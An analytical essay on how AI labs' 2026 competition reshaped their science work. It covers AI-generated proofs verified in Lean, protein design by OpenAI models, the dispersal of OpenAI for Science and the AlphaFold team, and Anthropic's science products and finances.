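On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, produced by an internal Claude research model. The company's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) gives its length as five pages. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version from its source files and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. The result contradicts papers that Enflo and another mathematician had each posted in 2023.

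Calculation-heavy physics is moving the same way. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate a quantity that describes how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a precision that requires a huge calculation. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's site, he reports that Claude did it within a month. He chose the problem because researchers knew in principle how to solve it, which made its difficulty easier to judge than that of a proof that needs a clever idea.

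### Why mathematics moved first

These results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. That covers only the successes, and OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If each failure cost as much as each success, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or around $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the top of that range is about a tenth of what Hill and Stein estimate for one experimental protein structure. These figures leave out people's time and, above all, the cost of training the model, which OpenAI would have paid anyway.

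Proofs were also easy to check. Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps and rejects it unless every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The October collection showed the value of these checks. Only 42% of its results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI soon withdrew three papers without one because someone had found a sign error.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. As SiliconANGLE pointed out in August, a person has to judge that, and also whether the result matters. Go Check Yourself shows how someone can check the match. Its auditors traced every definition in Anthropic's statement back to the basic library to confirm that it described a Hilbert space. They also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof. This work requires care,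 but it takes only days and an ordinary computer.

Checking a result in biology takes a laboratory. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) gave this as the reason AI had brought gains to mathematics and physics sooner. OpenAI had run into the problem with an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, which it built with Retro Biosciences to redesign proteins. Larger versions trained on more data scored predictably better, just as language models do. But OpenAI warned that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because nobody knows whether higher scores mean proteins that work better in real life.

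### Proteins from a language model

In November 2026 OpenAI tried its general-purpose models on protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how they design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. A user can describe in words what the protein should do, and the model proposes how two molecules might fit together, then writes programs to search for suitable shapes.

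The main laboratory test was to design small proteins that stick to a target protein, which is how many drugs start. GPT-6.2 worked out protein shapes for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked candidates to test, and the company Onava made 322 of them. Thirty-five, or 10.9%, bound to their target. Eighteen of these bound to the immune protein IL-17A and only one to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

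RFdiffusion, a specialised protein designer from 2023, had an experimental success rate of 19% in its original study, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because only some of the targets were the same. The general models did better on computer benchmarks, according to OpenAI figures reported by the two outlets.

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
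|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a requested overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that benchmark. Memorised examples may also have raised scores on some of the computer tests. In another laboratory round, the models rewrote the binding loops of antibody fragments, and 70% of 182 new versions still bound. This was an easier task because the original fragments already bound.

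The models remain weak at AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence. Binding is only the first of many properties a drug needs, and Onava did not test whether the proteins were stable, safe or active in the body.

OpenAI's models solved around 9% of the mathematics problems, including partial solutions, and 11% of their protein designs worked. The problems aren't comparable in difficulty, and failures take more work to identify in biology. A failed proof uses a few hours of computing, while a failed protein takes up laboratory time because Onava has to make and test it to find out whether it works. If a model's success rate in mathematics fell to 1%, OpenAI could still run it on every problem and use Lean to check the results. At that rate in biology, a laboratory would have to make about a hundred proteins for every one that bound.

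### Where specialised models are still ahead

Weather forecasting shows that general-purpose models don't always lead where results are easy to check. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting a few days, yet the best AI system for hurricanes is a specialized model. The version Google DeepMind released in 2025 was trained on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. It produces 50 possible scenarios for each storm, up to 15 days ahead.

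In its 2025 announcement, DeepMind compared the model with the European weather centre's ensemble model, which runs many physical simulations of the same storm. DeepMind reported that its model could forecast a storm's path about a day and a half further ahead with the same accuracy. An extra day of warning can give a city time to evacuate.

A language model learns mostly from text. A written proof contains the whole argument, but text about a storm contains very little of what the atmosphere was doing at thousands of places and heights. Weather services had spent decades collecting the hurricane model's training data, much as biologists had filled the Protein Data Bank before AlphaFold. A general-purpose model could run the hurricane model and explain the forecast, just as GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to supply its protein sequences, but somebody still has to build the specialised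 model first.

When no test can settle whether a general-purpose model's work is good, another model may have to judge it, and models tend to prefer their own output. The co-scientist, for example, relies on a model to rank ideas before anyone tests them. If Gemini has this bias, a tournament between its hypotheses will favour ones that sound like Gemini. This is a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will spread quickly to fields where the hard part is judging which questions are worth asking.

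### What product money can pay for

For some sciences, the choice between discovery and products has become much easier. The ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI was preparing as its next major model. Willison (2026) noted that each result cost under $2,000, but that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI tests its models on open research problems while it develops them, so the same work that improves the product can also produce a theorem. It says it is working to release the model behind the October results as well. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models in forms made for scientists, called GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

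This applies best to mathematics, theoretical computer science, calculation-heavy physics and algorithm design, where a general model can produce most of a result and a computer can check it. In those fields, a lab can train one model to be both an assistant and a scientist. AlphaEvolve, an algorithm-discovery tool built on Gemini, also made Gemini cheaper to train. This doesn't prove that product revenue was necessary to fund the model. A patron as rich as Google could have funded it too, but labs in 2026 expected customers to cover most of the cost.

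Using the model for research still takes chips that customers might want. At the prices OpenAI reported, mathematics needs few of them, but some projects cost more. Willison mentions an Anthropic search for weaknesses in cryptography that used $100,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that labs charge for. Specialised models also take chips to develop, because each needs its own training runs and years of failed designs, which training an assistant doesn't replace.

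A lab can divide its chips between science and products more easily than its people. Experts spent months defining the right score for AlphaEvolve, and Anthropic's researchers had to read Claude's proof before they published it. OpenAI is paying for workshops so that mathematicians can understand what its model found. Work on weather and protein structure needs teams who know the subject and its data, and their managers have to protect them from product deadlines.

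Data can also separate product work from scientific work, even in mathematics. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a dispute broke out over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) said that the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a frontier lab's tools on unpublished discoveries. A lab that sells a research assistant and also races to solve its customers' problems gives them a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves. In biology and weather, the problem is that products like ChatGPT don't generate the useful data, such as protein structures and wind measurements.

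Experiments limit the pace of discovery in biology, medicine and materials. A better general-purpose model may raise the share of protein designs that work from one in ten to one in five, which would halve the number of proteins a laboratory has to make for each success. The laboratory would still have to make those proteins and spend months testing what they do in living cells. To do this work, an AI lab has to pay for laboratory space and biologists out of the same budget that pays for its products, or find a partner who already has them.

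## OpenAI and Google DeepMind break up two science teams, 2026

While general-purpose models were learning to prove theorems, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broke up teams they had formed to do science. OpenAI dispersed its OpenAI for Science group in April 2026, and in July the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Executives at both companies gave similar explanations, saying their main language model could now do more of the scientific work. Many employees blamed the race with rival labs.

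### A small team at OpenAI

Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer until September 2025, when he left that job to start OpenAI for Science. Weil (2025) announced it in a thread on X, saying he wanted to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that would speed up discovery. He planned to hire a few academics who were among the best in their fields, good at explaining science and "completely AI-pilled", and to pair them with a few OpenAI researchers. Together they would try to prove that the models were ready to help with fundamental science.

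Weil's main example came from his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had given GPT-5 Pro an open problem from a paper on convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of bowl-shaped functions. In 17 minutes the model improved the paper's result by 50%, and Bubeck checked the proof himself. Unlike DeepMind's AlphaFold team, which had spent years building a separate model for one problem, Weil mostly wanted to show what OpenAI's existing models could do. His group started badly, because that October he made a mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems.

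### The December code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and briefly overtook its competitors. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) pointed out that Altman's "code red" reversed the companies' positions from three years earlier, when Google had raised the alarm over ChatGPT.

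Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal. *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report on the memo, says OpenAI would free up staff by delaying advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. These were all products, so the memo itself is poor evidence that OpenAI moved resources from science to ChatGPT.

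The better evidence concerns compute. OpenAI researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits" to start a project. The Financial Times spoke to ten current and former employees for a report that The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. People close to the company said executives had often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee said "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said OpenAI had been closing projects unrelated to language models for a year, so the squeeze probably began before Altman's memo.

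Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said long-term research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and that the company had hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves.

Chen and the employees could both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 chips, gave 60 to long-term research and used 55 of those 60 for language models. Most of the compute would go to long-term research, as Chen said, but long-term researchers working on anything else would compete for the other five. Chen gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to the real split.

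### Jerry Tworek's dispute

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, and later ran the team behind its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He left on 5 January 2026 to do kinds of research he considered difficult to pursue there. The Financial Times reported that he wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

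In Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, a podcast recorded a few days later, Tworek said he had found it hard to keep doing risky, pioneering work at the company. He thought measures such as user growth now took priority, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. People familiar with the dispute instead told the Financial Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. Chief scientists are supposed to make that kind of judgement, and Pachocki might have refused Tworek even if ChatGPT had had no competitors.

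The dispute was also about how to build better AI, not whether to use it on proteins or physics. It supports the claim that OpenAI had narrowed its AI research but has little bearing on what happened to Weil's group. The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change of strategy, but these are weaker evidence still, since neither person's complaint was about compute. Andrea Vallone reportedly felt she had an "impossible" job protecting the mental health of users who had become attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

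### Prism and the end of OpenAI for Science

Weil's group kept working during the code red. In January 2026 OpenAI released Prism, a free online workspace where scientists could write papers with help from one of its models. In a report that month, OpenAI (2026) argued that much of what slows science down is reading large literatures, turning ideas into mathematics and code, checking calculations and deciding which experiments to run. Prism helped with only part of this work. It was a product as well as a science project, and OpenAI could offer it to scientists without doing any science itself.

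On 10 March, in an interview for the podcast Accelerate Science Now, Weil discussed OpenAI's part in the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission and what it could mean for fields such as fusion. OpenAI for Science had lasted seven and a half months when the company spread the group among its other research teams. Weil announced his departure on 17 April, the same day as Bill Peebles, who had led Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) described both exits as part of a reorganisation of the company's sprawling range of products.

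OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that spring that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and AI that can "go and solve hard problems for you" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for those two.

Brockman's second priority could cover a lot of science, and he supported it with an example from physics. A physicist had given OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time, and 12 hours later it had a solution. Brockman said that after seeing such a result, "you have to double down, you have to triple down". But he was talking about the GPT models, not a science department.

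Brockman cared more about how a project worked than about whether it was research or a product. He said Sora was on a different branch of the technology because OpenAI had built it very differently from GPT, and that developing both with limited compute was very hard. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it was based on GPT. By that test, a scientist who asked GPT to prove a theorem was on the favored branch, while one who wanted to train a separate model of proteins or the weather probably wasn't. When Kantrowitz asked if OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes".

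OpenAI's scientific output grew after it dispersed the group, with the ten mathematical results in August, the Navier–Stokes proof in September, the hundreds of results in October and the protein designs in November. In mathematics, at least, it's hard to argue that OpenAI needed a separate science team to produce discoveries. It's less clear what happened to the other part of Weil's plan, bringing in leading academics who could choose problems and explain the results. Mathematicians were still struggling to understand the October proofs weeks after OpenAI published them.

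### Google falls behind on coding

Gemini 3, which had alarmed OpenAI, didn't stay in front for long. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three DeepMind engineers who blamed the company for not prioritizing coding. One of them thought the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were working on agents that could carry out whole programming tasks.

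Those agents proved useful well beyond programming. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which can organise files and draft documents for people who don't code. OpenAI had also been slow. Brockman told Kantrowitz that its models did very well in programming competitions but had no exposure to the messy code that real companies use, and that OpenAI got serious about this only around mid-2025.

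Early in 2026 Google moved Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, to a group called Code Strike. The group was working on a better programming assistant to help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Financial Times reported this, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

Then Anthropic previewed a powerful new model called Claude Mythos. In April Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke to hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to move faster. In the preceding months he had been telling important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. Reuters attributed this to two people familiar with his remarks, in a report The Business Times reprinted as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

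Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May and promised to release it in June. The company missed that date and another in mid-July, and it still hadn't released the model by early August, though it had released three smaller ones. Reuters' sources said Google had held the model back because internal tests showed it was behind rivals in areas such as coding. The head of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that Google's best released model now ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google acknowledged that it had to improve at coding and agents and said its teams were working on it.

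The engineers' account fits poorly with the view that science held Google back. They said the company had neglected one product area in favor of others, chat and search, and didn't claim that it should have closed the AlphaFold team sooner.

### Where AlphaFold's authors went

On 29 July 2026 news outlets around the world repeated the Financial Times report that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The newspaper analysed staff changes and talked to people familiar with them, and found that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other teams over the past year. DeepMind confirmed that some had gone to projects built around Gemini and others to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Several had moved to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether.

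Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, described this as a change of method. He told the newspaper that the lab had focused for nine years on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, and that "the strategy has evolved" (The Decoder and other outlets carried his remarks). DeepMind would now concentrate on Gemini-powered systems that help scientists with their research and eventually automate parts of it.

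The break-up was less sudden than some coverage made it look. Hassabis and Jumper won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, about 21 months before the report, but The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* put the gap at less than a year. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which would put them before August 2025, when Google still cared more about chat than coding. The Financial Times said most of the authors had moved within the past year. Both statements can be true if "many" means less than half, but DeepMind's can't apply to the transfers to Code Strike, which happened in 2026.

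### Had AlphaFold finished its job?

The scientists Scientific American interviewed weren't upset. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP competition, said of DeepMind, "they did it. What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group's work had helped make AlphaFold possible, said she would have done "exactly the same". The predictions were still online, DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code and made the trained model available to academics in 2024, and other groups had built their own versions. Moult didn't think the break-up would seriously harm the field, because other people were now doing the work.

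There is a good case for ending the project. A lab that keeps a successful team together for its own sake may be paying very good researchers to make small improvements that a university could make. Some of the authors also moved to other scientific problems, as one would expect at a lab committed to science once it had finished one.

But Moult's question about the next mission is harder to answer. Kohli described a change in how DeepMind does science, and deciding that protein structure was solved wouldn't explain that change. DeepMind could have given the same team another grand challenge, such as RNA or the way proteins move, both of which AlphaFold 3 handles badly. The Next Web called an AI scientist "a bigger, vaguer goal than folding a protein". Meta had the same difficulty with Galactica.

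Competition explains the transfers to coding better than those to fusion or genomics. DeepMind named the destinations but did not say how many people went to each, so the overall balance is unknown. Still, it sent Jumper, the team's best-known member, to a group that existed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. AlphaFold's success freed him to do something else, and competition with those companies seems to have determined what he did next.

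The change may also be good for science. A Gemini system that works in a hundred fields could do more than a specialised model in one, and OpenAI's record in mathematics after April gives this some support. The risk is in fields such as weather, where specialised models are still ahead. DeepMind still works on particular scientific problems, since it moved people to enzymes, fusion and genomics, but Kohli no longer described such projects as the centre of its strategy.

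### Jumper leaves without giving a reason

Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. In his post he thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him by putting him in charge of AlphaFold six months after his doctorate, and said he would rest before starting his new job. Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* that he called DeepMind a "special place". He gave no reason for leaving, as the Chinese technology writer 听雨 (2026) noted in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, though many people assumed that he was unhappy with the turn to products.

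The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that neither Jumper nor Anthropic had disclosed what he would do there, which makes his move hard to interpret. He may have wanted to return to proteins, since Anthropic was expanding in biology, or to continue his most recent work, coding, in which Anthropic was ahead of Google. Bloomberg had reported that some DeepMind employees and executives feared their company had no clear coding product to offer businesses. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, a third AlphaFold researcher, also joined Anthropic.

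Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described a flurry of departures across the industry at the same time. Two days before Jumper's announcement, Noam Shazeer had left DeepMind for OpenAI. Shazeer was one of the leaders of Gemini and a co-inventor of the transformer, and Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and some of his colleagues from Character.AI. He worked on Google's most important product and wasn't short of support, so a lab can lose people who are central to its plans as well as people it has moved aside.

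### Hassabis becomes chair

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day. He became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job as head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, left the same day to start a company.

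In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google published the notes that Pichai and Hassabis had sent to staff. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up and "stay focused on the AI frontier". He also wrote that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI and science, and that the new roles would let the company do both. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his operational duties to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He would also spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic, because he had always believed that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health".

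Kavukcuoglu's own message was mostly about Gemini. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he said his main concern was a clear path to delivering "our ambitious Gemini roadmap" on the way to AGI, and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

On paper, Google put Hassabis in charge of science and Kavukcuoglu in charge of competing in AI, but Hassabis's job comes with less power. When he ran the lab, he had the power to start AlphaFold and keep a team on it even though it brought in little direct revenue. As chair, he advises the people who now decide how DeepMind uses its chips and staff. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Pichai didn't mention the AI for Science team, though he may have taken it for granted. Hassabis still controls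 a budget at Isomorphic, which works on medicines rather than science in general.

Staff in London disagreed about whether he had been promoted. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and noted that DeepMind no longer had its own chief executive. One of them said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Some staff regretted the change less than others. One engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini part of the office, but had seen Brin working hard there. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. But at a staff meeting on 6 August, employees learned that some teams were moving out of DeepMind into the main company, according to two of Reuters' sources.

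DeepMind's managers had failed to win legal independence in 2021, and now the lab had lost part of its remaining independence. This time Google had a reason to act, because Gemini was behind. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is failing, the company usually reorganises and reallocates compute.

Gemini has done better since. By December 2026 Google had released Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available to the public alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, as the trade publication PPC Land reported, up from about 950 million when Hassabis stepped aside. The recovery doesn't prove that the reorganisation worked, because Google was already training Gemini 4 before then. It does suggest that Google was delayed in the summer, not dropping out of the competition.

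### From a rival's release to a researcher's project

Events at the two companies followed a similar sequence, and the evidence gets weaker towards the end of it.

1. **A rival releases something better.** Altman declared his code red within weeks of Gemini 3, and Brin held his meeting as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. The releases are public, and independent testers ranked the models, so this step is easy to confirm.

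2. **The company's leaders choose one priority.** Journalists at the Wall Street Journal saw Altman's memo, and Google published Pichai's note. Brin's remarks come from anonymous sources, but they fit what Google did next.

3. **Executives move chips and people towards it.** Brockman said openly that OpenAI couldn't afford to develop both Sora and GPT. The refused requests for compute rest on anonymous employees, and Chen disputes their account of OpenAI's priorities. At Google, the best evidence is the transfer of Jumper and Adler to Code Strike. Neither company has published figures that would show how much compute long-range research lost.

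4. **Other research has to fit the main model or find another home.** Kohli described the new strategy on the record, and OpenAI dispersed Weil's group. Here the cause is in doubt, because general-purpose models were getting much better at science and a lab without rivals might have made the same choice. The best evidence for competitive pressure is a comparison with Anthropic. In April 2026, the month OpenAI broke up its science group, Anthropic bought a small biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million in stock. Anthropic was ahead in coding at the time and could afford to expand into something else. One comparison can't settle the matter, especially since Anthropic wanted to sell its biology tools.

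5. **Researchers who want to do something else leave.** Tworek said that this was why he left, while Jumper gave no reason. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers, which show that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Of those who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought that stricter rules on publishing may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. But the employees whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned exhaustion, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in labs that hadn't yet gone public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

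## Science as a business product at Anthropic, and what the 2026 accounts show

In the spring of 2026, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were moving scientists onto their main models, Anthropic bought a biotechnology company. It then began selling a research workbench to laboratories and running its own experiments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in 2025 that selling to businesses would pull a lab towards useful science. In October 2026, Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, so outsiders could see for the first time how much of its research customers were paying for.

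### Why Amodei prefers business customers

Amodei made the argument in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the Big Technology podcast, released on 30 July 2025 and transcribed by The Singju Post. He imagined Anthropic improving a model's knowledge of biochemistry from undergraduate to doctoral level. Perhaps 1% of people using a chatbot at home would care, he said, but to the drug company Pfizer it would be the biggest deal in the world, and Pfizer "might pay 10 times more".

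Teaching a model graduate biochemistry would therefore bring in revenue for a lab that depends on businesses, but almost none for one that depends on consumers. Amodei said the focus on business "gives us better incentives to make the models better". He thought this focus would lead to the medical advances he had described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, along with more ordinary uses in finance, law and insurance.

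Amodei also has a personal reason to care about medicine. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to about 95%. His father's death helped turn him from physics to biology. He later moved to AI because he thought biology was too complex for human researchers to work out alone.

Anthropic did not start with this business plan. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei said in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). He told Kantrowitz that the company had been trying to improve its models at many things when one of the best engineers he had worked with said that a new Claude model was the first to be of any use to him. Coding companies adopted it quickly, and Anthropic "doubled down". The Pfizer sale was hypothetical, but when Amodei explained in 2025 why business customers were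 the right ones, he was partly describing customers Anthropic already had, who were programmers.

### What the customers buy

Most of Anthropic's money comes from organisations, about 85% in 2026 according to the investment firm InterCapital. In the first nine months of the year, 79% of revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and the rest from subscriptions, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*.

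Anthropic's customers mainly buy help with software. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest driver of growth. Its annualized sales had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic has never reported revenue from scientific research separately, and Sacra has seen no sign that it is commercially significant.

Part of Amodei's argument still holds. Business customers do notice when a model gets better, because many of them use both Anthropic and OpenAI and, as Sacra describes, move their work to whichever has the best model after each release. The improvements they notice are in coding, which still helps science indirectly. OpenAI's GPT-6 models design proteins largely by writing programs, and AlphaEvolve finds new algorithms the same way. A lab paid to improve its model's coding will therefore improve some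 of the model's scientific work too, though this won't ease the shortage of experimental data.

Coding also appeals to a lab because, as Amodei told Kantrowitz, a model that codes better "helps you to develop the next model". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read the whole share filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of Anthropic's plan is to have AI take over more and more of the work of improving AI. If so, selling to businesses is a better argument for reaching AGI quickly than for putting biochemistry first.

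Businesses also want AI to be cheap. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had cut back on Claude Code because of its cost, and predicted that Anthropic would work on making it cheaper before making it more capable. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Amodei doesn't seem to think business demand alone leads to good uses. In an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in January, he urged AI companies to steer their customers towards new lines of business and away from using AI only to save on labour.

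The way Anthropic charges also weakens the Pfizer example. Its business customers mostly pay by the token, and the price is the same whether the text is about an enzyme or a website. According to Sacra's price list, Fable 5.1, then the most capable Claude model on general sale, cost $50 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 cost $10. Pfizer could therefore pay five times as much per token for a better model, but to pay ten times as much in total, it would also have to use twice as many tokens.

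### What Anthropic has built for scientists

Anthropic began by partnering with the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle that studies brains and cells, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States. Unlike an AI lab, both have laboratories full of biologists and data that isn't on the internet.

Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio in April 2026. That was a lot for a small start-up, but Anthropic took in about that much revenue every two days that summer.

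Claude Science followed on 30 June. It is a workbench, still in a test version, that connects Claude to scientific databases, analysis software and the customer's own computers. A biologist can describe a question in ordinary language, and the model can look up the relevant records, write and run an analysis, and report the results. For a large job, many copies of the model can work on different parts at once. Anthropic's products generally connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models tools and data, and store repeatable procedures in files called Skills. A laboratory could use a Skill so that the model checks every new dataset the same way its staff do.

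Claude Science runs on the same models that write code, so it improves whenever they do, and Anthropic spends little extra compute to offer it. Biology, however, needs its own access rules. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Fable is open to any customer, while Mythos, which has different safeguards, is available for life-science and security work only through approved programmes, presumably because the knowledge that helps a vaccine designer could also help someone make a weapon. This restriction limits how fast the science business can grow, while most coding customers face no equivalent limit.

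OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Claude Science is GPT-Rosalind, a version of its GPT models for life-science research, while Claude Science is mainly a set of connections around models Anthropic already sells. OpenAI's approach could produce a model with more knowledge of biology, but the company has to redo some of the work whenever it releases a new general-purpose model. Both products would pass the test Greg Brockman applied to Sora, because each belongs to the same branch of technology as its company's main product.

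Anthropic also has its own wet lab, where it can test the model's suggestions with physical experiments. In September 2026 it reported a search in which about 950 Claude agents went through biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. The search helped identify a system of enzymes, and researchers were still investigating what the enzymes do. Even if every token had been charged at Fable 5.1's output price, the search would have cost a customer no more than $10,500.

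That is tiny compared with what coding customers spend. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, averaging about $2.2 million. A drug company would have to run around 200 searches like the enzyme one in a year to spend that average. A large company might well do that, but it would be one customer among thousands.

Anthropic's programme on neglected diseases fits Amodei's argument least. These diseases mostly affect people in poor countries, and drug companies have little commercial reason to study them because the patients can't pay much. No business customer will pay ten times more for a model that is good at studying them. Anthropic has to fund the work as Google funded AlphaFold, with money earned from something else.

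### A supplier that competes with its customers

A drug company that uses Claude for research may reveal which protein it plans to target, one of its most valuable secrets. Anthropic now owns a biotechnology start-up and a laboratory, and has hired John Jumper without saying what he will work on. OpenAI has already had a dispute with outside mathematicians over unpublished work on the Navier–Stokes problem. That dispute was mostly about credit, but one over a drug could involve a patent worth billions of dollars.

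One Anthropic customer in the legal field has already reacted to this kind of competition. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, relied on Claude. After Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra.

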